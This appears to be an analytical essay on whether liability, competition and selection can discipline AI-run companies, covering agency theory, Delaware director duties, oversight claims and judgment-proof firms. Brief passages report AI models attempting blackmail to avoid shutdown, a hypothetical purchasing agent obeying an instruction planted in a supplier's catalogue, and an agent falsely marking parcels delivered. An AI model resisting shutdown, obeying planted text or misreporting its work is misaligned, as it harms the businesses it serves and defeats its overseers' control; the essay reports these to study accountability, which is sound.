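# Can liability, competition and selection discipline organisations run by AI?

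## How human managers are held to account, and what changes when an AI manages

In an AI-run organisation, an AI system makes the managerial decisions (what to buy, what to charge, whom to hire, which risks to take) without routine human supervision. The system is usually an AI agent, which is software built around one or more AI models that can take actions, such as placing orders, sending messages and moving money, as well as answer questions.

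Human managers are kept in check by inspection of their work and by the consequences they face when things go wrong. An executive who ruins a company may lose her job, her bonus and her reputation, and in bad cases a court may take her savings or her freedom. Customers leave a badly run company for its rivals, and a company that loses enough of them closes. These consequences come after the decision and don't require anyone to have understood it at the time. This makes them attractive for AI, since an AI agent can make more decisions in a day than any person could read. Whether they still work when no human made the decision depends on how they worked on humans.

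### Three degrees of delegation

When people say that an AI "manages", they may mean that it advises while a person decides, that it decides while a person keeps a veto, or that it decides without routine supervision and people learn of its decisions from accounts, complaints or logs. Only the third arrangement makes an organisation AI-run.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, draw a finer scale of five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver signs off consequential actions and otherwise hears from the agent only when it is stuck. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. They treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a mediocre one run unattended.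 So better AI does not by itself produce an AI-run organisation, because somebody has to choose to stop supervising, and that person is an obvious candidate for liability.

The veto is weaker than it looks. Feng and colleagues worry about users who lose interest and approve whatever appears on the screen. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal authority. A worker in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI in workplaces, described one system as "like a new manager", with a person coming in once a week to check that staff were following it rather than to check the system itself.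 An organisation can drift into unsupervised AI management while its written procedures still give managers a veto.

By December 2026, most companies that used AI at board level used it only for advice. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) lists an AI observer without a vote at International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi, a pilot at Lloyds Banking Group in Britain, and an AI member with voting rights on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. Most jurisdictions require directors to be natural persons. AI had gone further below board level. In all five management cases in *From Tool to Agent*, the employer had built the system into its workflow, where it replaced or constrained what people used to do by hand. Unsupervised AI management of a whole company existed mainly in trials with small real businesses and in proposals from Delaware and Argentina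 for companies that an AI could lawfully manage.

### A delivery company and its manager

Suppose the owner of a delivery company with thirty vans hires a manager to run it. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026), owners give managers discretion because managers can react to things nobody foresaw. A rule that fixed the price of diesel, for example, would lose money in a week when the price fell. But the manager can also use her discretion to serve herself. She may give the maintenance contract to her brother. She may put off servicing the brakes, because the saving raises this year's profit and her bonus, while any crash would come in a later year. The owner would see the higher profit but not the condition of the brakes.

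This is the agency problem, the difficulty of getting someone who decides on your behalf to serve your interests when you cannot see all they do. In the standard treatment, *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to her. Its cost has three components. The principal spends money on monitoring, which in their usage covers budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as observation. The agent may spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing that she will not do certain harmful things or will compensate the principal if she does. The residual loss is the value lost because her decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best. In the delivery example, the owner pays an auditor and caps the manager's spending,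 the manager puts up a deposit that she forfeits if she breaks the rules, and some brakes still go unserviced. Trying to prevent every missed service would be a mistake, because at some point further auditing costs more than the losses it prevents.

Company law also constrains the manager and protects the owner. The manager owes fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who handles other people's affairs. The two main ones are loyalty, which means putting the company's interests before her own, and care, which means deciding with proper attention. The brother's contract raises a problem of loyalty, and the brakes raise one of care. The owner has limited liability, which means he can lose what he put into the company but does not owe its debts. If he put in £200,000 and a van with bad brakes causes £1 million of injuries, the victims can claim against the company's assets and insurance,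 but ordinarily not against his house. As *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes, quoting the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, investors with capped losses spend less on protecting their positions. Limited liability therefore gives the owner less reason to check the brakes himself.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that the agency problem remains when the owner replaces the manager with an AI agent, even though they think the agent has no interests of its own. The owner cannot write down everything he wants, so the agent pursues what he did write. If told to deliver quickly, it may mark parcels as delivered while they are still in the van. The agent also acts on information the owner never sees, and he sees its results but not the actions and reasoning behind them. They illustrate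 this with a purchasing agent that reads a planted instruction in a supplier's catalogue to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. It places forty orders at a fifth above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order. They conclude that incentive pay, the usual remedy for wayward managers, "has no purchase" on such an agent, which leaves monitoring and built-in constraints.

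Arbel and colleagues reject the premise, arguing that AI agents do have goals. In their account, these goals emerge from the training data, the rewards used in training, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the situation, and no human fully controls or shares them. If so, a competent agent will refrain from an act when the penalty would, on balance, set back its goal. The dispute is partly about words, since neither side thinks software has human wants such as time off, and both accept that it can pursue something other than what its owner meant. They disagree in substance about whether a penalty can ever matter to what the agent pursues. The legal scholar Noam Kolt is among the doubters. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports his argument that rewards, penalties and enforcement methods designed for human agents may not carry over to AI agents.

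Fiduciary duty, like pay, is a weaker check when an AI manages. Fagan expects the duties of loyalty and care to matter less as automation becomes complete, because they have less human discretion to govern and the remaining human comes to resemble a trustee guarding property. Bana and Julka insist that the duties stay with human directors however much an AI shapes the board's deliberations. These positions are compatible, because directors keep their duties even as software takes over most of the conduct those duties used to govern. At the delivery company, a court could still examine how the owner chose the agent, what limits he set, and how long he left it unsupervised.

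### Inspection and consequences

Human oversight means people inspecting an AI system's decisions, with the power to stop or change them. Discipline by consequences means control through what follows a decision, such as penalties, lost business, dismissal or failure. Human organisations use both. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the main financial risk survive partly because some people initiate and implement each decision while others ratify and monitor it. For example, an owner exercises oversight when he reviews and approves a manager's plan for a second depot, and imposes a consequence if he dismisses her when the depot loses money.

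Managers can face consequences from people they don't answer to. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, calls one person accountable to another when she is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can punish or reward her for how she does it. Chief executives are accountable to their boards in this sense, but not to their customers. A customer who switches to another courier still hurts them, even if she doesn't know that the company has a manager.

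The case for relying on consequences begins with the price of oversight. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) report that organisations find it difficult to maintain human oversight of every agent and its decisions. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model of the trade-off. Let *a* be the share of the agent's actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* a measure of how far unreviewed errors spread through one another. The expected cost per action is then

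*T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)*

When the expected harm from an unreviewed action, *h*, is larger than the cost of reviewing it, *c*, the owner should review everything. When *h* is smaller and errors spread (*β* > 0), the share of actions to leave unreviewed that minimises total cost is *a\** = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), or all of them if that figure exceeds one. With *β* = 1.5 and expected harm at 0.3 of the cost of review, *a\** is 0.78, so a person should review about one decision in five. If harm is 0.8 of the cost of review, *a\** falls to 0.08, and a person should review nearly all of them. Nobody has estimated these parameters, as the model's proposers admit, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

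The formula also does not specify whose harm counts in *h*. An owner who considers only his own costs will count only the harm that reaches him. A cyclist's broken leg is an external harm, one that falls on someone outside the organisation and does not appear in its accounts, until a court makes the company pay for it. Liability can therefore work through oversight as well as replace it, because it raises the *h* that the owner faces and so leads him to buy more review.

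### Incentives and filters

A consequence can improve decisions in two ways. It can act as an incentive, changing what a decision-maker chooses, as when the manager services the brakes because she fears a lawsuit. It can also act as a filter, removing decision-makers who chose badly, whatever they feared or intended, as when the owner dismisses her and hires someone more careful. Fearon makes the same distinction about voters in his subtitle, between "sanctioning poor performance" and "selecting good types".

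The effects of incentives and selection are hard to tell apart from results alone. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite Glass Corporation, which fits car windscreens, when it moved its workers to piece rates (payment per unit of work). Output per worker rose by 44 per cent, and profits rose too. Part of the gain came from people working harder and part from the firm attracting and keeping more productive people. An executive's contribution, however, is harder to measure than the number of windscreens a worker fits. Lazear (2002), in *Output-based Pay*, cites Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy's 1990 finding that chief executives' pay barely moved with the value of their firms, and he saw little hope that a tighter link would supply the right incentives. So even for humans, one should not assume that incentives alone explain how well top executives perform.

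Liability, competition and selection by survival combine the two mechanisms in different proportions. In selection by survival, organisations with worse results shrink or close while others grow or are copied.

| Pressure | As an incentive | As a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The manager services the brakes because she fears a claim | Damages bankrupt the company, or a court bars her from running another |
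| Competition | She keeps deliveries punctual because customers can leave | Customers do leave, and the company shrinks |
| Selection by survival | Not needed | Badly run couriers close, and others copy the survivors |

Liability relies most on incentives. Apart from compensating victims, its main purpose is to deter an act by making the expected penalty larger than the expected gain. Deterrence requires a decision-maker who takes the penalty into account. A filter, which removes organisations that fail, does not, so it is the natural fallback for anyone who doubts that AI agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues think that competent AI agents do respond, but they still include a filter as a backup for the agents' mistakes. They propose a company that humans own and AI systems run. Its AI managers need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so they have an incentive to share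 control only with AI systems whose goals match their own. If a manager misjudges this and gives broad control to a system with competing goals, the company runs out of money and computing power and "dies".

This argument relies on an analogy with human firms, and it has gaps. A filter acts only after the damage is done, and it needs many organisations that differ from one another and whose results reflect the quality of their decisions. It also removes organisations that lose money, which are not necessarily the ones that do harm. A courier company that skips brake servicing may outlast its careful rivals if it never pays for the injuries. With AI, it is unclear what the filter removes. Dismissing a human manager takes her judgement out of the company, but when an AI-run delivery company closes, the same model may go on running a hundred others unless their owners notice and switch.

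### What an executive can lose

A human executive can be held to account because she has wealth, liberty, a career and a reputation to lose. Under personal liability, she can lose her own wealth or liberty for harm linked to her conduct, so her savings and any shares she holds in the company are at risk. An AI agent that replaces her owns nothing. It spends the company's money, so a fine on the company takes nothing from it unless the agent needs that money for whatever it is pursuing.

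Human managers can be imprisoned, and AI managers face no close equivalent. Shutdown is the one usually suggested. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models, in scenarios built to create a conflict, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. This is some evidence that the prospect of shutdown can affect behaviour, but because the models resorted to blackmail, it is poor evidence that the threat would produce careful management. It is also unclear what would be shut down, since ending one running copy leaves the others untouched.

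When an AI manages, the career and reputational consequences of bad decisions tend to fall on somebody else. A dismissed human manager loses future salary and has to explain herself to the next employer, whereas an AI agent has no future salary to lose. If a customer drops the agent, the developer loses that business, and more if word spreads, so it has a commercial reason to care how its model manages. But the people at the developer did not make the decision and may never hear of it.

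The humans around the AI keep all four, so one response is to aim the consequences at them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that the central question for law is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when AI systems cause injury. Arbel and colleagues reply that this will often fall short. The responsible person may be abroad, insolvent or hard to find, and even a careful one cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does without losing the benefit of having it. They compare the situation to a legal system in which Wal-Mart could be sued for an employee's murderous rampage but the employee could not. The comparison works well for the employer but less well for the employee, who has a prison sentence to fear. They propose giving the AI a substitute by letting it manage assets in the company's name that a court can seize. At the delivery company, those assets would be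 the vans and the bank balance. The threat of losing them would get the brakes serviced only if the agent expected to need the assets later and connected their loss with the state of the brakes.

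## Personal liability of directors and officers when software decides

An AI agent has no savings from which to pay damages, but the directors who put it in charge usually do. Their personal liability can discipline an AI-run organisation only if courts hold them responsible for decisions the agent made and the prospect of paying changes how they supervise it. Delaware law matters most here because most large American companies are incorporated there.

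### From the agent's decision to a claim against a director

Suppose the board of a Delaware delivery company with outside shareholders hands routing, pricing and van maintenance to an AI agent. The agent puts off brake servicing to save money, and a van fails to stop at a crowded crossing. The people it hits sue the company, which pays them $50 million. They can generally reach a director's own money only if she personally took part in the wrong. The greater threat to her is a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf to recover its loss from the people who ran it.

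The shareholders might first allege a breach of the duty of care. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that before making a business decision, directors must inform themselves of the material information reasonably available to them. The business judgement rule protects directors who do so. A court presumes that they acted on an informed basis, in good faith and for the company's benefit, and it does not ask whether the decision was wise. To overcome that presumption in a duty of care claim, shareholders must show gross negligence.

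The rule covers decisions. The board decided to put the agent in charge of maintenance, not to leave the brakes alone, so a court would look at how the board made that choice. If the directors asked how the agent had performed in trials, what it could do without approval and who would be told if a service was overdue, the rule should protect them however bad the crash was. If they relied on the agent without asking such questions, it may not. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, points out that a director may not know how a tool was designed, what data it was built on, whether its information was complete or which alternatives it evaluated. He concludes that the rule will not protect her if a court treats her reliance on the tool as a failure to inform herself.

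Directors rarely lose money even when shareholders prove a breach of the duty of care. The year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware's legislature allowed companies to adopt charter clauses that release directors from damages for careless decisions, and most large companies have one. These clauses do not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so the delivery company's shareholders would probably have to prove one or the other.

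### How much a board may delegate

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers, or on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. According to Petrin, provisions of this kind do not cover AI tools. On his view, a director who believed a mechanic's report that the brakes were sound would have a statutory defence, but not if the report came from an AI agent. He suggests, by analogy with the rules on experts, that directors should use AI output in good faith, check that the question lies within the tool's competence, and select the tool with care.

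Irvin, Tucker and colleagues, in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, propose dealing with part of the problem by contract. Companies usually promise to indemnify directors who acted in good faith, which means covering their legal costs and losses. The proposal would add a sentence saying that directors act in good faith when they rely on information from the company's officers, even if AI produced some or all of it. That would help settle whether the company pays for a director's defence, but a court could still find that she had breached her duty.

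Courts have rarely had to decide how much a manager may delegate to software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider an algorithm's risk score when sentencing, so long as they made the final decision themselves. The Federal Court of Australia took a similar view of directors in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), in remarks that did not decide the case. It accepted that AI could help directors get through long board papers, but said that technology "cannot displace judgment". A federal court in California seemed less troubled by delegation in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). Employers had used Workday's software to screen job applicants, and the court allowed a discrimination claim against Workday to proceed because the employers had delegated a core function to its tool. Petrin reads the court as objecting to the alleged results, not the delegation, but doubts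 that its reasoning extends beyond discrimination law.

An AI-run organisation goes further than any of these cases, because nobody reviews the agent's choices before they take effect. A board that set one up and then read nothing would fare badly under the approach in *Bekier*. But directors cannot make themselves safe by avoiding AI either. Petrin argues that failing to use a tool may also breach the duty of care once the tool is commonplace and clearly improves results. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, predicts in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a director's duty will increasingly include knowing how her company uses AI day to day. The prudent course for a director is to use AI and keep a record of having questioned it, although that record would not prove that she understood the answers.

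### The oversight duty

When shareholders have no board decision to challenge, they usually claim that the directors failed to oversee the company. Lawyers call this a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 ruling of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court. Directors must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has systems for reporting problems to them. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), they breach this duty if they utterly fail to put any reporting system in place, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it.

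An opaque AI agent could give shareholders an argument under either heading. Irvin and colleagues suggest that if neither the managers nor the board can follow the agent's decisions, a court might conclude that the company has no system capable of informing the board. If whistleblowers or outside experts have publicised the danger, directors who carried on may have ignored a red flag. The risk also has to matter to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, after a fatal outbreak of listeria. The shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, which the court considered "mission critical". Brakes are similarly central to the delivery company's business, so its board would be at real risk of liability if it had arranged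 to receive no reports on them.

A board that does receive reports is much safer from liability. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors over a door plug that blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight in January 2024. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises boards and welcomed the decision, describes the reforms Boeing had made after two earlier crashes, including a board safety committee and management presentations on safety at every meeting. The shareholders argued that nearly every update about manufacturing risk was a warning the board had ignored. The court replied that even gross negligence was not enough. Directors must know that they are failing in their duties, and a red flag must closely resemble the disaster that follows it. On that reasoning, the board of a delivery company that received a monthly brake report from the agent, discussed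 it and recorded the discussion in its minutes would probably escape liability, even if none of its members could tell a true report from a false one.

*Duty of Oversight* (2026), in its account of the Boeing case, quotes Chancellor William Allen, who decided *Caremark*, calling an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Some claims do survive a motion to dismiss. In a February 2026 case, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss allegations that directors and officers of eXp World Holdings had ignored clear signs of sexual misconduct at work, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). Surviving dismissal gives shareholders bargaining power, because most defendants would rather settle than go to trial.

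No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Attorneys at the firm Akerman also knew of no final decision (*Operational AI Washing*, Law360). The Court of Chancery had dealt with AI in other kinds of dispute. One 2026 case turned partly on a chief executive's conversations with ChatGPT, which the court used as evidence that his stated reasons for firing a subsidiary's executives were a pretext (*Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). In another case, the court treated false statements about a product's AI capabilities as possible fraud (*Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

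The ChatGPT case is indirectly relevant to oversight, because a claim that depends on what directors knew is easier to prove when they have typed their thoughts into a chatbot. The same is true when an agent's logs show that it sent them a warning and they closed it unread. Bongiorno and colleagues think, however, that opaque systems make monitoring and later investigation harder.

### The defence that the AI acted on its own

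If a company could escape liability by blaming its software, there would often be no loss for shareholders to recover from directors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, among other things, that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument, found it liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind courts, but lawyers cite this one widely.

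California has put the same principle into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant can still raise other defences, including that its AI did not cause the injury, that somebody else was partly at fault, or that it could not have foreseen what happened.

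Foreseeability is likely to be the harder issue. Petrin thinks that when managers cannot easily anticipate an AI system's harms, claimants will find it harder to show that the managers breached a duty. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, disagree in part. Negligence depends on whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it came about. Published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions have made that kind of harm foreseeable, so in their view anyone who uses an agent accepts the risk that it will behave unpredictably. This seems right for the delivery company, which could have predicted that an agent with orders to cut costs might skip a service, even though it could not have predicted which one.

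The argument weakens the company's defence more than its directors'. A company can be negligent for failing to foresee a danger it should have foreseen, but under the Boeing ruling, a director who failed to foresee the same danger has not acted in bad faith.

### From personal fault to company liability

Petrin expects this gap between the company and its managers to widen. His argument starts from the courts' usual practice of finding a human wrongdoer before holding a company liable. In Britain and Canada, a company is liable because someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" did wrong, or because a more junior employee did wrong and the company must answer for it. If an AI agent made the decision and every human involved behaved reasonably, neither ground applies.

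Petrin believes such cases will be rare, because a court can usually trace the harm to poor design, testing, selection or supervision. He identifies two remaining gaps: unforeseeable harm that occurs although everybody took reasonable care, and offences that require an intention or knowledge that no human had. He proposes giving the company a duty of its own. A court would ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care, without looking for a culpable employee. Some American courts already do something similar when they pool what several employees knew and attribute the total to the company, a doctrine called collective scienter. He prefers a company duty to making AI systems legal persons, which might shield the humans behind them. He also opposes strict liability (liability without fault) for all AI, because the danger varies so much between uses.

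Petrin expects personal fault to matter less inside the company as well. Managers would become stewards who answer for the quality of systems and controls, and much less for their own contribution to any decision. His shorter account, *Corporate Accountability for AI*, suggests that courts may eventually judge the remaining human fiduciaries solely by the safeguards they put in place. This is a long-run forecast, and he says that AI has not yet transformed directors' duties and that the law still expects directors to exercise their own judgement.

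The law in Petrin's future would look much like *Caremark*, which already judges directors by their reporting systems. If courts kept the requirement of bad faith, a director would answer for only one thing and almost never be in breach of it. The company's liability would then have to affect the people who choose and supervise its agents in some other way, such as through their pay or their prospects of keeping their jobs. Whether this would be a great loss depends on how much personal liability had achieved before.

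### How often directors pay

Indemnification by the company and directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance can both protect a director from having to pay for a lawsuit herself. In a derivative suit, Delaware law limits indemnification to her legal costs, since the company would otherwise be paying damages to itself. D&O insurance can cover the damages or the settlement. Policies typically exclude deliberate fraud and crime, though the exclusion often applies only after a final judgment or an admission. When Irvin and colleagues wrote, in the early years of commercial generative AI, insurers had no standard exclusion for AI-related claims. A director's personal exposure would rise sharply if one became common.

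Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, tried to count how often the protection failed for outside directors (those with no management job) of American public companies from 1980 to the end of 2005. Settlement papers often do not show who paid, so they searched cases and news reports and surveyed by telephone 24 law firms acting for plaintiffs, 67 acting for defendants or insurers, and 15 insurance companies and brokers. They found thirteen cases in which outside directors had paid anything themselves, including legal fees. Ten involved failures of oversight. They acknowledge that they may have missed a few early cases.

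Shareholders filed 3,239 federal securities cases against public companies between 1991 and 2004. Thirteen is about 0.4 per cent of that total, and the true rate must be lower because the total excludes twelve other years and all suits under state law.

Only one of the thirteen payments, in *Van Gorkom*, followed a trial. The case settled for $23.5 million, of which insurance covered $10 million. The company's buyer paid the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity, and the chief executive made the donation for several who would have struggled to afford it. The largest payments followed the collapses of WorldCom, where twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million between them, and Enron, where ten paid $13 million to settle the securities claims. Black and colleagues call such cases a "perfect storm", in which the company is insolvent, the expected damages exceed the insurance,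 the legal claim is unusually strong, and the people at fault are rich enough to be worth pursuing. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a cross-border study, found that outside directors in other countries also rarely pay.

The count is two decades old, but recent cases fit the pattern. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that shareholders had sought at least $7 billion from Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta directors over privacy failures. The case settled after one day of testimony, with money from insurers. Blue Bell's leaders went to a full trial in early 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) links this to their lack of insurance. Even so, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors were very likely to win, although their testimony about the company's reporting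 systems had surprised the court.

Executives are more exposed than outside directors. Black and colleagues excluded executives from their count, but mention that Jerome Swartz, a founder of Symbol Technologies, paid $4 million in a 2004 settlement. The thirteen cases are a good guide to the risk for an outside director who approved an AI agent at a board meeting, but a weaker guide to the risk for the executive who chose the agent and set its limits.

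### What the numbers do to a director's incentives

Suppose that having people review the delivery agent's maintenance decisions would cut the yearly chance of the $50 million crash from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Suppose also that, if the crash happens, a director has a 1 per cent chance of paying $500,000 of her own. These figures are invented, though the 1 per cent is generous by the standard of the count above. Write Δ*p* for the fall in the chance of harm, *H* for the size of the harm, *q* for the chance that she pays, and *L* for what she pays. Then each year:

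- review saves society Δ*p* × *H* = 0.01 × $50,000,000 = $500,000;
- review saves the director Δ*p* × *q* × *L* = 0.01 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $50.

The director's saving is one ten-thousandth of society's. This ratio, *qL*/*H*, does not depend on how well the review works, so better review tools would not close the gap. A review that cost the company $100,000 a year would be excellent value for society, but if it also took the director one evening of reading, fear of paying damages would hardly persuade her to do it.

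Harsher rules help only to a limited extent. If she were certain to pay the $500,000 whenever the crash happened, review would be worth $5,000 a year to her. If she were certain to lose a personal fortune of $5 million, it would be worth $50,000 a year, still a tenth of its value to society, because she cannot lose more than she has. A solvent company that paid for the whole harm would save the full $500,000 a year. This supports Petrin's shift, at least where the company has the money and somebody inside it minds losing it.

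The calculation leaves out two things that favour personal liability. Black and colleagues think the main threats to a negligent outside director are the time, aggravation and damage to reputation that a lawsuit brings. If a crash carried an even chance of a lawsuit that she would pay $200,000 to avoid, review would be worth another $1,000 a year to her, twenty times the value of escaping damages. They also found that board members greatly overestimated their risk of paying. A director who wrongly put her chance of paying at 20 per cent would value review at $1,000 when the true figure was $50. But exaggerated fear may also lead good candidates to refuse to serve and make those who do serve too cautious. In a companion article, *Outside Director Liability: A Policy Analysis* (2006), Black and colleagues suggest that near-zero personal liability for outside directors may be justifiable.

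### Evidence that exposure changes conduct

The best evidence that personal liability can change managers' behaviour comes from nineteenth-century banking. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880. When a national bank failed, its shareholders could owe creditors a further sum up to the face value of their shares, and bankers usually held shares in their own banks. A wife's property traditionally passed to her husband on marriage, so his creditors could claim it. New married women's property laws protected it from them, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have quite different amounts at stake because one had married before the change and the other after.

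Banks whose managers had married after a change in the law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as age. But the effects were strongest among those whose liability had fallen the most, as one would expect if liability was the cause.

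Koudijs and colleagues also checked whether exposed bankers had become too timid to finance industry. They used data on about 1,000 firms from the 1870 manufacturing census to study the adoption of steam power, which required a large upfront investment. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, and it made no difference whether the presidents of those banks had married before or after the new laws. Steam is only one kind of investment, but the result counts against the view that personal liability necessarily deters worthwhile risks.

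Unlike a modern outside director, these bankers owned much of what they managed, had no D&O insurance and took part in the lending themselves. The study shows that managers respond when a substantial part of their family's wealth is at risk, but it gives no reason to expect the same response to $50 a year.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime is a closer modern parallel. Since March 2016 banks have had to tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for which part of the business. If a breach occurs in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulators can fine her or ban her from the industry. The Financial Conduct Authority's rules prohibit her firm from paying the authority's fines for her, which removes one protection that American directors have.

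In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other main regulator, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under the regime for failing to make sure that the supplier was ready. He was penalised for how he had supervised the supplier, even though he had not written the software. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to an executive who deployed an AI agent without adequate tests.

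Evidence that the regime changed behaviour is weaker than the evidence from New England. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, most of the participating firms and managers said that conduct had improved, but they had reason to speak well of the regime because the Authority enforces it. All British banks also came under the regime on the same day, so there is no unaffected group of domestic banks to compare them with.

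### Scapegoats and control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company that built it. An AI-run organisation could appoint a junior "head of AI supervision", show her several thousand decisions a day, and dismiss her if one of them causes a death.

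In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona was involved in the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. American crash investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, and named this as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works.

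Defenders of personal liability reply that a person who expects to take the blame will insist on control. She will ask for spending limits, readable logs and a working off-switch, and will refuse the job if she can't have them. Without liability, an executive can let an agent act without limits and treat the results as bad luck.

The formula from the worked example helps to show when this reply succeeds. If a supervisor cannot tell good decisions from bad ones in the time she has, her review does not change the chance of harm. Δ*p* is then zero, and no penalty, however large, gives her a reason to review more carefully. But the executive who decided whether to deploy the agent, with what limits and for how long, could have changed the chance of harm a great deal, so liability makes sense for that choice. The TSB fine meets this test because Abarca could have demanded better evidence from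 the supplier. The New England bankers also meet it because they could refuse a loan. A supervisor who can neither slow the agent down nor switch it off does not meet it.

Boards do not always have the knowledge to make that choice well. In a 2025 survey of 638 American directors by the accounting firm PwC, which Bell cites, 38 per cent said that their boards received too little education about AI. The threat of liability might lead boards to get more, but it might equally lead them to buy a consultant's certificate that would look good in court without improving the safeguards.

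Under present law, scapegoating and weak incentives tend to affect different people. Charter clauses, indemnities, insurance and a requirement of bad faith protect outside directors, so few of them will become scapegoats and few have much reason to fear liability. An employee who monitors the agent has less protection, and hers is the name on the log. Merely requiring a company to name a responsible human could make this worse if it may name anyone it likes. Placing liability on whoever had the power to deploy and withdraw the agent would avoid much of the unfairness and give the incentive to someone who can act on it. This assumes that such a person exists, which would be less clear in the "Artificial Intelligence Company" (AIC) of the 2026 Delaware draft bill, where an AI agent manages the company and claimants may have to seek compensation from its owners.

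## Companies with limited liability and no human manager

If the delivery company's directors will almost never pay for a crash themselves, liability has to deter crashes by threatening the company's money, which its owners stand to lose. That requires the company to have enough money. A company is judgement-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A court cannot take more than the company has, so a company that would lose everything in a moderate accident would lose nothing more in a terrible one.

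### Why a company with few assets takes less care

Suppose a $200,000 brake programme would cut the yearly chance of a $20 million crash from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. A company that would pay for the crash in full expects to pay $600,000 a year without the programme and $200,000 with it. It saves $400,000 by spending $200,000, so it buys the programme. A company with $1 million in assets can lose only that amount, so the programme cuts its expected payment from $30,000 to $10,000, and it will not spend $200,000 to save $20,000.

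Write *c* for the cost of the precaution, Δ*p* for the fall in the chance of harm and *A* for the company's assets. As long as the harm exceeds the assets, the precaution pays for itself when

Δ*p* × *A* > *c*, or *A* > *c*/Δ*p* = $200,000/0.02 = $10 million.

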